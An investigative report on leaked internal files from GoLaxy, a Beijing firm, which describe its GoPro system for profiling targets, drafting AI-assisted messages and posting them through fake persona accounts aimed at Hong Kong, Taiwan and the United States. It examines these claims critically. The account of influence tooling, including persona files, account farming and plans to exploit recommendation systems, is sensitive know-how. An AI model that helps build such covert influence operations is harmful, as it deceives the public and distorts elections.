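# The GoLaxy documents: a Chinese firm's AI influence system and the 2025 leak

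## What are the GoLaxy documents, and who is behind the company?

The GoLaxy documents are 399 pages of internal files, nearly all in Chinese, from GoLaxy (中科天玑, Zhongke Tianji), a Beijing company that collects and analyses social media data. Among other things, they describe GoPro, short for "Smart Propaganda System", which was built to find people worth influencing, draft messages and post them through fake accounts. Two Vanderbilt University researchers, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, and a New York Times report, *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), brought the files to public attention in August 2025. The newspaper reported that the company had undertaken influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan and had collected data on members of the US Congress. Investigators of such campaigns usually see only the fake accounts, but these files include plans, pitches and technical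 drawings. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a report for the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, describes them as an "unusually detailed view" of such a company.

An influence operation is an organised effort to shift opinion in a target population, in this case with its sponsor hidden. The people who run one often use personas, which are invented online identities, each with a consistent background, language and set of opinions. A persona may use one account or several. A profile is a structured record of a real person or group, covering details such as career, contacts, stated views and posting habits. A company can hold thousands of profiles without ever having messaged anyone, so evidence that it collected data is not by itself evidence that it ran a campaign.

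### How the files came to light

In April 2025 a trusted colleague sent a link to Goldstein, a computer scientist who had once headed the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service. Goldstein was away at a conference. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, he checked the link for malware, opened it in his hotel room and found a set of PDFs in Mandarin, which he does not read. He did not want to paste them into a commercial chatbot. *The GoLaxy Revelations* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025), a podcast interview for the legal site Lawfare, records that he instead installed a language model on a closed network and translated the text in chunks through the night. He first noticed technical diagrams, then grids of faces, some of them US congressmen.

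Benson, a political scientist who speaks Mandarin and has lived in Taiwan, at first thought the files might damage his computer or be part of a scam, and that they probably weren't worth much of the pair's time. He changed his mind after reading them, especially a strategy paper that explicitly set out information warfare against targets such as Taiwan and the United States.

The researchers went public in early August with a guest essay in the Times, which The Salt Lake Tribune also ran as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025). Times reporters published their article separately. On 25 August, Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* (2025) described the pages as "being released in stages", and the full archive followed in September. On *The GoLaxy Documents*, the web page that hosts the archive, Goldstein and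 Benson say they released it because policymakers, journalists and the public should be able to examine the evidence directly.

Doublethink Lab, a civil-society research group in Taipei, published an analysis of the documents in March 2026, which The Online Citizen covered in English in *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). Ohlberg's study of the wider industry came out in April. Sources differ slightly on when Benson and Goldstein discovered the documents. Their *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) gives August 2025, the month of publication. Goldstein told reporters it was April, according to Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025), and that date fits better with the months of research that the two describe elsewhere.

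### What the archive contains

The GoLaxy archive is a mixed lot. Some pages are speeches and slides for presenting GoPro to senior officials. Others are the ordinary paperwork of a software business:

- A design specification for GoPro's group-analysis module lists memory requirements and database fields.
- A sales table for 2020 gives a security department a target of 42 million yuan, roughly six million US dollars, and assigns more than half of it to three salespeople whom the company had yet to hire.
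- A research group's plan for 2021 promises ten patents or software registrations and ten academic papers, with a search for core users in 2022 and 2023 and national-level projects from 2024.
- A note of 23 November 2020 fixes how long a bot must wait between tasks.
- A weekly report on online opinion in Taiwan, which carries the company's full name and the date 1 December 2023, covers the run-up to the island's January 2024 election.

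In some of the papers the writers replaced sensitive words with letters: Z for war, GJ for attack, QB for intelligence.

Most of the documents are undated. The dated ones are mostly from 2020, 2022 and 2023, according to The New York Times. A later specification, for a "QB analysis and monitoring system", has 6 March 2024 on its cover but includes a sample post time-stamped 11 March, so somebody evidently kept editing it after the cover date.

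The GoPro pitches describe Hong Kong's national security law, which took effect in June 2020, as recent, so they predate ChatGPT by more than two years. Much of the press coverage connects GoLaxy's personas with DeepSeek, the Chinese language model, but that connection comes from the company's website. Goldstein told Rozenshtein and colleagues that the files show older kinds of neural network, and that he and Benson extrapolated the move to generative AI from the partnerships GoLaxy advertised. The inference is reasonable, but the 2020 scripts contain no DeepSeek-powered personas.

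### Whether the files are genuine

The New York Times reported that the documents appear to come from an employee with a grievance over wages and working conditions. In October, Benson also described the source as a disgruntled employee. Neither account names this person or explains how the files reached the researcher who sent Goldstein the link, so the case for authenticity has to rest on other evidence.

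The strongest corroboration comes from former US officials, who told the Times that American spy agencies had information confirming GoLaxy's partnerships with Chinese intelligence and internal security bodies. This supports the files' description of the company's clients, but doesn't show whether GoPro worked.

Doublethink Lab looked for traces of GoLaxy on social media and, The Online Citizen reports, found four accounts that it confidently attributes to the company. Engineers whose names and photographs appear in the documents had followed or befriended two of the four. Even a forger with a staff list could not easily have arranged those connections. Ohlberg adds that GoLaxy had itself publicly listed security and military bodies among its clients.

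The dullness of the GoLaxy files also suggests that they are authentic, since it is hard to see why anyone would fabricate such material. A 2021 target sheet has "XXX" where the targets should be, and three sections of the 2024 specification contain only a note that the requirements are undecided and that the client wants as few steps as possible.

GoLaxy called the information the Times put to it "misinformation". Even if all the documents are genuine, their claims may not be true, since much of the material was written to impress someone. Benson said that on first reading he could not tell whether the writers were exaggerating their connection to the state.

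### From state laboratory to company

GoLaxy grew out of the Institute of Computing Technology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body that reports directly to China's cabinet. Ohlberg traces the firm to the institute's Software Research Laboratory, which dates from 1998. The guest essay gives 2010 as the founding year, but Ohlberg found an archived page from 2009 on which GoLaxy was already marketing a system for monitoring public opinion. The page used the 2008 scandal over Sanlu milk powder as an example of a crisis a client would want to manage. By the time of the leak, the company had nearly 1,000 employees, according to The Record.

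Spin-offs of this kind are routine. According to Benson and Goldstein, China's top institutions set broad security aims, the Academy develops the people and institutes to pursue them, and commercial spin-offs turn the research into products for state buyers. They count Geedge Networks, which makes a commercial version of China's internet censorship system, among these spin-offs.

GoLaxy entered the public-sentiment industry, made up of Chinese companies that monitor and steer online opinion for clients, mostly government bodies. The Communist Party treats an online uproar as a failure of governance, and Ohlberg notes that an uproar that gets out of hand can hurt an official's career. In 2016 a central directive made government units at every level responsible for responding promptly to such incidents. Courts, hospitals, universities and tax bureaus became regular customers alongside the police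 and the propaganda departments. No single company dominates the industry. Many vendors are offshoots of state media such as People's Daily and Xinhua, and others, like GoLaxy, come from research institutes. Besides monitoring, they often sell software for managing teams of paid or volunteer commenters.

Foreign platforms came to matter to Beijing partly because Chinese citizens and the diaspora use them, so scandals can start there, and partly because it sees them as a place where it competes with the West. Ohlberg concludes that GoLaxy is one example of a broad category rather than an outlier. This makes the leak more informative about China, though less remarkable as a story about one firm.

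### Shareholders, directors and a shared laboratory

The Wire China, a news outlet that covers Chinese business, examined GoLaxy's corporate records and found that the Institute of Computing Technology holds 20 percent of the company through its asset-management arm. The largest shareholder is Sugon, a state-controlled supercomputer maker that is on the US export blacklist and invested in GoLaxy in 2021. On paper, government entities beneficially own almost a third of GoLaxy, though that figure evidently counts only part of Sugon's stake.

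The overlap in people is at least as revealing. Wang Huarong, a GoLaxy director, is a vice president at Sugon and was still GoLaxy's president in August 2024. Another director, Liu Xinyu, is executive vice president of the firm through which the institute holds its stake. The sources name two different chairmen. The Wire China lists Yu Zhihua, a longtime Academy researcher and deputy director of a state-backed data science laboratory. Ohlberg lists Cheng Xueqi, deputy director of the institute and head of its Key Laboratory of Network Data Science and Technology. The post may have changed hands, but either chairman would also hold a state research job.

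Two scripts for GoPro presentations in the GoLaxy archive make it hard to tell the company and the laboratory apart. The speaker represents the "Zhongke Tianji" team (GoLaxy's Chinese name) in one script and the institute's Key Laboratory in the other. Both scripts put the team at about 50 people, use the same Hong Kong example with the same figures, and end with almost identical requests for support from the leaders of the Academy and the institute.

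The scripts differ on state backing, though. The GoLaxy speaker tells the audience that parts of GoPro are already in use at the Hong Kong and Macao Affairs Office, the Ministry of State Security (China's main civilian spy agency), the military's joint staff intelligence bureau, and front-line units of the Strategic Support Force, then the military branch for space, cyber and information warfare. The laboratory's speaker says that the team has been working without any state project or funding and has taken only the first step of a long march. Both accounts can be true if those agencies were using or testing components without paying for a programme. Still, anyone who cites the list of military and intelligence users should know about the laboratory's script.

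Other files describe a similar division of work. For the group-analysis module, the laboratory supplies the data and servers, while "the Tianji company" provides the security component. A note on profiling Hong Kong users mentions GoLaxy as an outside partner, which suggests that the laboratory wrote the note. Ohlberg suggests that GoLaxy is the commercial interface for a "Tianji Team" of researchers inside the institute. State employees at the laboratory may therefore have done some of the work that the press attributes to GoLaxy.

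### "Purely independent"

GoLaxy said in a statement to The New York Times that it was a "purely independent commercial enterprise" with no affiliation to any government agency or organisation. The share register shows that a state institute owns a fifth of the firm, so its claim to have no government affiliation is false.

According to The Online Citizen, a project overview on page 379 of the leaked files lists as clients the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet; the Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission; the Taiwan Affairs Office; and Unit 61716 of the People's Liberation Army, a base in Fuzhou responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan. In the GoPro scripts, the speakers hope to work more closely with the first two. The partner firms in the files include Meiya Pico and a subsidiary of iFlytek, both on the Entity List,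 through which the US Commerce Department restricts exports to foreign organisations. Outside the leak, The Wire China lists as customers the Communist Party's internet offices in Qinghai and Tibet, along with "A Unit", a label that military and intelligence buyers often use to hide their names in procurement records.

GoLaxy's website once carried similar information. After the Times asked for comment, the company began removing references to its national security work for the government. Goldstein told The Record that he and his colleagues watched pages disappear almost in real time, including a whole section on government relationships. Defense One reports that one deleted blog post showed GoLaxy pitching its AI tools to senior police and security officials. The deletions cast doubt on the company's claim to have no government ties, but they prove little about any particular campaign,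 since a company might remove such pages simply to avoid bad publicity or sanctions.

Having state shareholders and military clients does not mean that a firm takes orders from the state. It can still choose its own projects, write reports that no client ordered and exaggerate its importance to win the next contract. The guest essay in The Salt Lake Tribune acknowledges that nobody has publicly confirmed formal government control. The Times acknowledges that Beijing may not direct the company's daily activities, but cites current and former officials who have little doubt that the government endorses its information operations and that the party has ultimate control. Those officials did not publish their evidence. A client's order for a specific campaign would do much to settle the question. The closest thing in the GoLaxy files is the Taiwan report of December 2023, which ends with recommendations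 for what "our side" should do next but does not name its intended reader.

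## How was the GoPro system supposed to work?

GoPro's designers intended it to detect political events, choose targets, generate text and distribute that text through fake accounts on foreign platforms. Two presentation scripts from 2020 describe the system most clearly. They accompanied a video demonstration and used Hong Kong's national security law as their main example. The specifications, notes and work plans elsewhere in the GoLaxy archive are a useful check on this sales material because the engineers wrote them mostly for one another.

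### Detecting political events

The system starts by collecting news and posts. According to the company's script, GoPro's data platform covers eight million sources, from newspapers to messaging services, and gathers material on Hong Kong, Taiwan, the United States and India, among other places. Language-processing software sorts this material into the day's main political events. For each event, it estimates how much attention people are paying, how the discussion is developing, and where the main media outlets and accounts stand.

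The New York Times found figures in the files for how much GoPro collected: 1.8 million WeChat articles a day, four million posts from X and only 10,000 from Facebook. The difference between X and Facebook may explain why the Hong Kong example relies on Twitter, as X was then called. Data collection is the most believable part of GoPro, since GoLaxy had been selling public-opinion monitoring for more than a decade.

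### Choosing targets in Hong Kong

The second function identifies the people and organisations behind an event. The company's speaker says that the team was monitoring 9.66 million Twitter users, along with 180,000 users in Hong Kong, and had identified from these more than 3,000 main participants, over 100 online opinion leaders and over 20 news outlets. If all the people came from the Hong Kong group, about one user in 60 would be a main participant and one in 1,800 an opinion leader. The speaker attributes the selection to "broad-spectrum association", but neither script explains that term, defines a participant or gives an error rate.

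The two scripts also differ on what the figures cover. The laboratory's speaker gives the same 3,000 participants and 100 opinion leaders, but draws them from the 180,000 Hong Kong users and links them only to the security law. The company's speaker includes a second event, a planned visit to Taiwan by Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state. A second event and millions more users should have produced more names, so the totals are better read as figures for a demonstration than as a count of Hong Kong people GoLaxy later messaged.

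Even the 180,000 is probably an estimate. According to an undated note on profiling Hong Kong users, the team wanted to cover 200,000 of the roughly 750,000 people there who used Twitter. It had to infer where account holders lived, and had so far found more than 170,000 accounts that were "possibly" in Hong Kong. If the scripts drew on the same set of accounts, as the similar numbers suggest, some of the 180,000 may have lived elsewhere.

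According to the design specification for GoPro's group-analysis module, an operator enters keywords, important accounts, a time period, a platform and a region. After a slow background search, the system returns a list of matching accounts, with a page of statistics on the group and another on each member. It breaks down the topics of media outlets and other priority accounts in more detail than those of ordinary users.

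### What a profile holds

The contents of a profile vary by project. The archive has field lists or templates for three kinds of profile. The Taipei Times (2026), drawing on Doublethink Lab's analysis, described a fourth kind, which covers Taiwanese politicians.

| Project | What a profile holds |
|---|---|
| GoPro group analysis, undated | Names, sex, birthday, email address, location and self-description; counts of followers, posts, reposts and comments; activity, keywords and topics |
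| Hong Kong Twitter users, undated | Account details, sex, age, occupation, location and education |
| Monitoring system, March 2024 | Biography, education, career, linked accounts, family tree, social ties, public statements and their stance, languages used and usual hours online |
| Taiwanese politicians | Party, job history, birthplace, residence, education, religion and a short biography |

The 2024 system's designers planned to take basic facts about people from Wikidata, the public database linked to Wikipedia, and add what the software could extract from those people's posts and from news coverage.

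Goldstein and Benson go further in their guest essay in The Salt Lake Tribune, describing dynamic psychological profiles and content customised to a person's values, emotional tendencies and vulnerabilities. None of the field lists in the first three rows has an entry for personality or emotional weakness. The closest support comes from the laboratory's speaker, who counts "group psychological profiling" among GoPro's early abilities, and from a research proposal on "smart propaganda", which lists the analysis of psychological vulnerability among the subjects to be studied. In September 2025 a Taiwanese official told the Taipei Times (2025) that GoLaxy "appears to be developing" psychological profiling tools from data on 5,000 Taiwanese, but the official was citing the Vanderbilt research, so the statement isn't independent confirmation.

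The small amount of data per account is another reason for doubt. According to the Hong Kong note, the team's collection included about 32 million Twitter accounts and 246 million pieces of content, an average of fewer than eight per account. Active users would have posted far more than that, but the team had little from which to judge most people's character.

A profile could still guide a message even if it contained no psychological information. The laboratory's speaker says that profiles record people's behaviour, active hours, political leanings and opinions, so that those steering opinion have precise targets. In one set of planning slides, the team would use "human plus algorithm" to post "rational" comments under those of anti-China accounts, hoping to divide the groups around them. To do this, an operator needs to know whom to answer, on what subject and at what time of day.

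The Taiwan projects sorted people by political camp. According to The Online Citizen, one project aimed to collect at least 50,000 news articles and sort the people named in them as hardline, friendly, swing or neutral, with at least 1,000 key people in each group. GoLaxy also built a knowledge graph, a database that connects people, parties and places. The Taipei Times reported that users could search it for politicians in the "pan-green" camp, the side more wary of Beijing, who were organising anti-China campaigns in a particular area. Both projects would help an operator choose a message for a faction, but they did not offer enough to write one for a single person.

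### Generating the text

For the third function, the laboratory's speaker describes four writing tools. One continues a passage the user has begun, one suggests source material, and one drafts longer texts. The other rewrites a draft into several versions with the same meaning but different wording, which would let many accounts make the same point without repeating one another. Both speakers present AI as an aid to the writer, and neither says that AI decides what to argue.

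The company's speaker says the team builds its arguments by looking for falsehoods and gaps in logic in what critics say about China. It also looks for disagreement on the other side and quotes it. The speaker's example is Elon Musk, whose favourable remarks about China's handling of Covid could be used to answer Western criticism. The script calls this using the opponent's spear against the opponent's shield. Finding such a quotation takes some political judgement, and the speaker credits AI only with help in drafting.

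### Which AI, and when

No language model is named in the scripts, and text generators available in 2020 could have done the writing they describe. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), GoLaxy created personas with tools including DeepSeek's reasoning model, and allegedly used them before Taiwan's 2024 election and against opposition to the 2020 Hong Kong law. But GoLaxy could not have used that model, R1, in either campaign. According to *DeepSeek完全实用手册* (路, 邓 and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese handbook on DeepSeek's models, the company was founded in July 2023 and released R1 on 20 January 2025, a year after the Taiwanese vote. GoLaxy could in principle have used an earlier DeepSeek model in Taiwan, but nobody has produced a document showing that it did.

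The better-supported claim, which the Times took from GoLaxy's website, concerns only the company's public platform. Goldstein and Benson's essay names R1 as the platform's model. Goldstein went further in August 2025, telling Thomson, a reporter for The Register, that "some of the documents refer to the company using DeepSeek". A search of the archive's machine-readable text finds no such reference, but many of the slides are stored as images, so one of them may contain it. Goldstein may also have been thinking partly of GoLaxy's website, since he went on to describe the company removing mentions of the technology from it. Any slide that mentions DeepSeek must date from July 2023 or later, so it cannot describe the Hong Kong work of 2020.

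The March 2024 specification is among the latest dated files, and the AI it describes mostly recognises and classifies content. It reads text in video frames, transcribes speech, matches pictures to videos and scores the tone of posts. GoLaxy evidently began using DeepSeek afterwards. Ohlberg lists GoLaxy among the firms that say DeepSeek's products have made their monitoring systems more effective. Ohlberg also expects language models to matter most for campaigns abroad, because the industry is short of people who write foreign languages well.

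### Distributing it on foreign platforms

The documents call foreign social media an "uncontrolled environment", meaning that Chinese authorities can add content there but cannot censor it. The laboratory's speaker says the team had built up "several hundred" humanlike bot accounts on Twitter, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms. An operator could make them post, comment and repost in batches from a single control panel. Under the scheduling note of November 2020, many bots could publish the same message at once.

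How much of this ran without people is uncertain. Jasper Hewitt, an analyst at Doublethink Lab, told the broadcaster TaiwanPlus that GoLaxy was "developing" a completely automated system. Ohlberg describes the company as experimenting with automatic comments, reposts and likes. She says that across the industry, fully autonomous systems are still largely in testing and most products depend on human operators. The Times could not tell from the documents whether GoLaxy had ever used GoPro to generate and distribute targeted propaganda automatically. The planning slides use the phrase "human plus algorithm", which suggests that the team expected people to do part of the work at that stage.

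The system's weak point was account farming, which means creating fake accounts and keeping them active so that they pass as real users. The laboratory's speaker told the visiting leaders that foreign platforms police accounts strictly, and that farming bot accounts on a large scale takes a lot of money and technical work. In the scheduling note, the engineers complain that they had too few internet addresses and so had to space out likes and follows. The research group's 2021 plan assigns 23 named people to five areas of work, with six each on text generation, opinion analysis and profiling. It assigns one person to account farming, which it marks as still to be developed.

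Another research proposal was for reaching people through the platforms' own recommendation systems, the software that decides which posts or products a user sees. The researchers wanted to study how these systems choose content and where they are vulnerable, so they could use them to covertly deliver chosen messages to chosen users. They justified the work partly by citing American military research on social media, and they described existing techniques as easy to detect and limited in effect. The proposal contains aims and research topics but no results. It is evidence of what the researchers wanted to be able to do, and GoPro's four functions don't depend on it.

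### Bots and personas

The Record described GoLaxy's personas as identities "handcrafted for a single target", and Benson told its reporters he was most impressed by how adaptable they were. Goldstein was more careful in the same article, saying that generative AI can produce detailed personas that are, "in theory, tailored to the individual". He and Benson acknowledge in their essay that the documents contain no specific examples of the conversations such personas would hold.

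The scripts describe a cruder system. A few hundred accounts could not have supplied a separate persona for each of more than 3,000 participants in Hong Kong, so each account would have had to address many people. The slides on account farming contain persona files, in which an operator sets an account's nationality, language, time zone, interests, social role and political leaning. The software then matches the account's routine activity to those settings, which makes the account look like a real person's but doesn't enable it to argue with anyone.

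A separate plan comes closer to what the researchers describe. According to The Online Citizen, GoLaxy meant to simulate the preferences, thinking and language of target audiences and generate at least 100 virtual personas. The personas would interact in Mandarin, Hoklo (often called Taiwanese) and English, across ten scripted scenarios, using text, photographs, audio and video. In December, the Taipei Times (2025) summarised a report in the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun that describes the same idea in more detail. According to that report, the company studies influential people's values, psychological tendencies and even dialect, then creates fictional characters with similar traits who can join discussions.

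The Taipei Times reported in March 2026 that GoLaxy had already created the 100 personas, but The Online Citizen describes them as a plan. Both outlets drew on the same Doublethink Lab analysis. The Online Citizen is more likely to be right, because "at least 100" characters and ten scenarios look like targets in a project contract. GoLaxy clearly wanted personas that could hold a conversation, but nothing in the scripts indicates that the bots it said it already had could do more than post in batches.

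### How far the team had got

The company's speaker says that GoPro can already follow politics, find targets in real time, create high-quality content and hit back quickly. The laboratory's speaker claims much the same abilities, but only in preliminary form, and admits that the system is some way from meeting the state's needs. The institute had made smart propaganda one of its eight priority fields, and the team included seven senior researchers, though it still had no state funding.

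Neither speaker gives a figure for the effect on readers. In its script, the company lists "scientific" assessment and feedback among the technical problems to solve in distribution, but reports no result. It claims only one achievement, a "certain political effect" in the relevant state departments, which are its customers.

The planning slides are more frank about the weaknesses of the team's intelligence reports. They say the team has no access to special data and no operational setting to work in, and that the reports have too little depth or inside information. They propose attaching the team to a "base" or a "bureau" whose name the slides' author has replaced with asterisks. For GoPro itself, the slides recommend concentrating on one election in Hong Kong and two languages, Cantonese and English, raising a batch of accounts, and adapting existing technology wherever possible. The research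 group's plan for 2021 was similarly modest. Its goal for 2020 and 2021 was to settle the system's basic form and framework.

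## What was done in Hong Kong, Taiwan and the United States, and what does GoLaxy deny?

In the leaked documents, GoLaxy claimed to have helped government agencies steer opinion in Hong Kong, and its team proposed a campaign around an election there. It built a large database on Taiwan and recommended organised online commenting before the 2024 vote. There is evidence of data collection and election monitoring in the United States, but none of a campaign. No source measures the effect on public opinion in any of the three places.

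### Hong Kong

Goldstein and Benson write in a Salt Lake Tribune essay that GoLaxy used its technology to minimise opposition to the 2020 security law, "correcting" critics through an army of fake profiles. The New York Times reports that the company spread narratives that played down public dissent. The closest support for these claims in the machine-readable text of the GoLaxy archive is one sentence in the company's presentation script. After describing how GoPro narrowed 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users to a list of targets, the speaker says the next step is to hit back quickly at the targets' fallacies. The Chinese sentence has no subject and no marker of completed action, so it could describe work the team had done or only what the system was for. The speaker quotes no posts and gives no dates or message counts.

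The speaker is clearer about helping others. According to the script, parts of GoPro had already given government departments "technical support" on Hong Kong, Taiwan and China's disputes with the United States, including support for steering public opinion. It is unclear from this whether the company, the laboratory or the agencies did the posting. The team could have posted something with several hundred bot accounts, but that is a small number for Hong Kong, which has more than seven million people.

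The plan for a Legislative Council election comes from slides headed "considerations for next steps". Their author lists elections in Hong Kong, Taiwan, Macau and the United States as possible subjects for intelligence reports, but picks only the Hong Kong one for GoPro. The team would build a working system in two or three months, build up accounts on Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Telegram, and use them to post the comments meant to divide China's critics. According to the last slide, the team still had to settle the schedule, budget and staffing. The slides are undated but mention Covid-19. The election was due in September 2020 but was held in December 2021, and nothing in the readable files shows that the team was ready for it.

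Pro-Beijing posts from the period wouldn't settle the matter either. Ohlberg notes that other Chinese bot networks, such as Spamouflage Dragon, were trying to discredit Hong Kong protesters on Western platforms. A post defending the security law could have come from any of them, or from someone who supported the law.

### Elon Musk and China's Covid policy

The New York Times also reports that, during China's Covid lockdown, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to amplify Musk's praise of China's pandemic policies, hoping to answer Western criticism and raise support for "Zero Covid". The campaign seems to have made little difference, and public opposition eventually forced the government to drop the policy.

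Musk appears only once in the archive's machine-readable text. In a script apparently from 2020, the company speaker uses him as an example of quoting the other side. The passage doesn't mention Zero Covid or boosting support inside China, and it doesn't describe a campaign that had taken place. The next paragraph describes pushing content across Twitter and Facebook, so the reporters may have read the two together. They may equally have had a later document, since some of the dated files are from 2022 and many slides are images. Until someone points to such a document, the Musk example is better treated as a proposal.

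Even if the campaign did happen, the end of Zero Covid is a poor test of whether it worked, because China blocks Facebook and most of the people whose opposition mattered would never have seen the posts.

### What GoLaxy collected on Taiwan

The Taiwan database is much larger than anything the files describe for Hong Kong. The Taipei Times reports that it contains 170 detailed files on politicians and covers 75 political parties, 1,478 companies, about 13,000 religious groups and nearly 24,000 civic organisations. It also holds about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every person on the island. Users could link these to more than 6.2 million news articles and social media posts and to about 5,000 social media accounts marked as targets. The documents call this "virtual-real mapping", which presumably means matching online accounts to real people and organisations.

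A diligent researcher could find most of the material on parties and politicians in public sources, but the newspaper describes the source of the household records as closed. Such data was on the market, so GoLaxy need not have stolen the records. *Chinese man wanted for data leak* (Chung, 2023) reported on a Chinese national suspected of offering Taiwanese household registration data for sale, and on a buyer whom prosecutors had also pursued. Nothing connects that case to GoLaxy.

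According to the files, the politicians' profiles were meant to support "narrative wars" in Taiwan. This stated purpose doesn't show whether anyone used a particular profile, or for what.

### The weekly report of 1 December 2023

The most concrete document on Taiwan is a ten-page report on online opinion from 25 November to noon on 1 December 2023, six weeks before the presidential and legislative elections. The ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which rejects Beijing's claim to the island, had nominated Lai Ching-te for president. Two opposition parties, the Kuomintang (KMT) and the smaller Taiwan People's Party, had just failed to agree on a joint ticket.

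GoLaxy's analysts counted 634,448 items that week, about 5 percent fewer than the week before. Only 94,791 of these were posts. The other 85 percent were interactions, such as comments, reposts, likes and views, although press coverage has cited the total as a measure of how much content the company tracked. Most of the posts (66,805) came from Taiwanese media, and the other 27,986 came from social platforms.

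The analysts' main finding was that the KMT was recovering. Its candidate, Hou You-yi, had chosen as his running mate Jaw Shaw-kang, a media veteran good at getting attention, and several polls put the pair close behind Lai. The analysts listed four lines of attack that the DPP was using against Jaw, including that he would overshadow Hou. They thought the People's Party was in trouble. Three of its members had quit within days, and 27.6 percent of the discussion of their departure was negative.

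The analysts also saw a weakness in the KMT's campaign. On 27 November Hou had proposed letting mainland students work in Taiwan and reopening talks on a services trade agreement with China that mass student protests had blocked in 2014. The analysts rated only 6 percent of the reaction to the student proposal as positive, and attributed this to the DPP's steering of the debate. They don't explain how they scored posts. The report also records that some KMT politicians had doubts about the proposal.

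Up to this point the document resembles the media digest that any political consultancy might send a client. On its last page the analysts turn to what "our side" should do, and make four recommendations:

- Watch for government spending or policy announcements intended to help Lai and undercut the KMT's case for dialogue with Beijing.
- Follow the dispute over whether Cynthia Wu, the People's Party's vice-presidential candidate, held US citizenship, and prepare for the possibility that her ticket would have to withdraw.
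- Treat the DPP's conciliatory campaign language as a cover for confrontation, and plan for a Lai victory.
- Mobilise a "net army" (网军) against the DPP's claims that the KMT was selling out Taiwan and that the trade agreement meant submission to the mainland.

The report matters because its fourth recommendation was for an outside power to organise online comments in support of one party in an election. "Net army" is a common term for organised online commenters, who may be paid staff, volunteers or bots. Goldstein and Benson's essay in The Salt Lake Tribune translates the idea as deploying bot networks to exploit divisions between Taiwan's parties, which is more specific than the Chinese. The analysts wanted commenters to defend the KMT from its rival, the DPP, and they call the DPP's campaign messages "cognitive warfare", so they present the intervention as defensive.

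The advice does not prove that anyone followed it. The report contains no draft posts, list of accounts, budget or timetable, and the rest of the readable archive contains no order to carry out the advice. The New York Times says the document was apparently a way to mobilise resources for information campaigns, and that the company "or others" could have pushed the messages. The essay mentions GoLaxy's work alongside the deepfakes and false corruption claims that circulated before the vote, but it attributes those to "China-aligned groups" and doesn't say that GoLaxy made them.

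Lai won the presidency in January 2024, keeping his party in power, though the Times describes its position as weakened. Former officials and experts disagreed about whether the Chinese effort had worked, and the result is compatible with either view. Without evidence that GoLaxy's advice led to any posts, the election result can't be counted as a success or a failure for the company.

### An election dashboard for the United States

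The March 2024 specification for a monitoring system includes a template for following that year's US election. A user would drag ready-made charts onto a page under eight headings, from early interest in the race to the inauguration. The charts include candidates' schedules, primary results, campaign funds, swing states since 1988, and the order in which foreign leaders congratulate the winner. When the software summarises the parties' platforms, it marks anything related to China in red.

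Nearly all of this would come from public sources, such as ABC News, the Federal Election Commission, polling organisations and betting sites. The designers say that the company had no database of events, and they leave several sources for later research. One chart breaks down the followers of prominent accounts by age, sex, education, occupation, active hours and the share who are single, which could help somebody choose an audience. But the template has no function for writing or posting messages, and most of what it displays would be familiar to anyone who follows the news closely.

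The lists of Americans are a separate matter, and published accounts of them differ.

| Source | Members of Congress | Others |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 117 current and former members | More than 2,000 political and public figures; 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters; journalists, scholars and entrepreneurs |
| The Salt Lake Tribune (the essay) | At least 117 | Over 2,000 political figures and thought leaders |
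| Defense One | At least 117 sitting lawmakers | More than 2,000 political and thought leaders; thousands of right-wing influencers; journalists |
| The Record | At least 117 Republicans | 2,000 public figures; thousands of right-wing influencers |
| The Online Citizen, on Doublethink Lab's analysis | Everyone in the 117th Congress | About 20,000 US companies; 10,000 researchers; 5,000 journalists; over 4,000 political figures; 1,000 academics |

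The figure of 117 members of Congress may be a mistranslation of "members of the 117th Congress". In Chinese, the two phrases can differ by little more than a counting word, so a translator could easily confuse them. Ballotpedia's *117th Congress* says that Congress sat from 3 January 2021 to 3 January 2023, which fits the dates on many of the files. If Doublethink Lab is right, the list covered all 535 seats in the House and Senate, and the better-known figure of 117 is far too low.

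Doublethink Lab's reading is more likely, because it would be quite a coincidence for a count of legislators to match the number of a recent Congress. However, all the representatives named in the documents that the Vanderbilt researchers obtained were Republicans, among them Byron Donalds, Chip Roy and Andy Biggs, and a list of the whole Congress would include Democrats. The page may show only a sample, though, and the Times itself thought it likely that GoLaxy had collected information on Democrats. Neither wording appears in the archive's machine-readable text, so the original is presumably on one of the image pages.

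The Online Citizen places these lists in the election template, but the template's written specification doesn't mention them. The 117th Congress had ended more than a year before March 2024, which suggests that the list came from an earlier project.

A list of politicians is evidence that GoLaxy collected data on them, but the Times found nothing in the documents to show how detailed the data was or what GoLaxy did with it. The Record wrote that GoLaxy's personas were "possibly" at work in the United States, but former US officials told the Times that they had seen no evidence of a GoLaxy influence operation there. Their view carries some weight because American spy agencies had been watching the company for signs of such an operation. The former officials also said that China had meddled in some local races in 2024 but largely stayed out of the presidential contest.

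### Four accounts, and the question of effect

Outside researchers have publicly tied only four accounts to GoLaxy. Doublethink Lab found all four, two of them through their links to company engineers. The Online Citizen's article doesn't give the grounds for attributing the other two, but it reports that one of the four was still active when the group published its analysis. Ohlberg writes that the accounts were at an early stage of development and did not yet appear to be part of sophisticated campaigns.

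The engineers' behaviour suggests the same thing. A programmer testing new software might carelessly link a fake account to an employee's real one, but anyone running a covert operation would avoid doing so. The discovery is good evidence that GoLaxy was experimenting with fake accounts, but weak evidence about the scale of the work, because the laboratory claimed several hundred accounts and researchers have found four. The others may have been well hidden or closed by the platforms, or there may have been fewer than the speaker told the visiting leaders.

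James Mulvenon, who studies Chinese information operations at Pamir Consulting, told The New York Times that GoLaxy was "an incredibly important company" with deep ties to China's security apparatus and military. He was much less sure of its results, saying that "information operations are harder than they sound" and that there were few good examples of success. Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says in the Defense One article that AI can add to such operations, but it "remains unclear whether it increases their impact".

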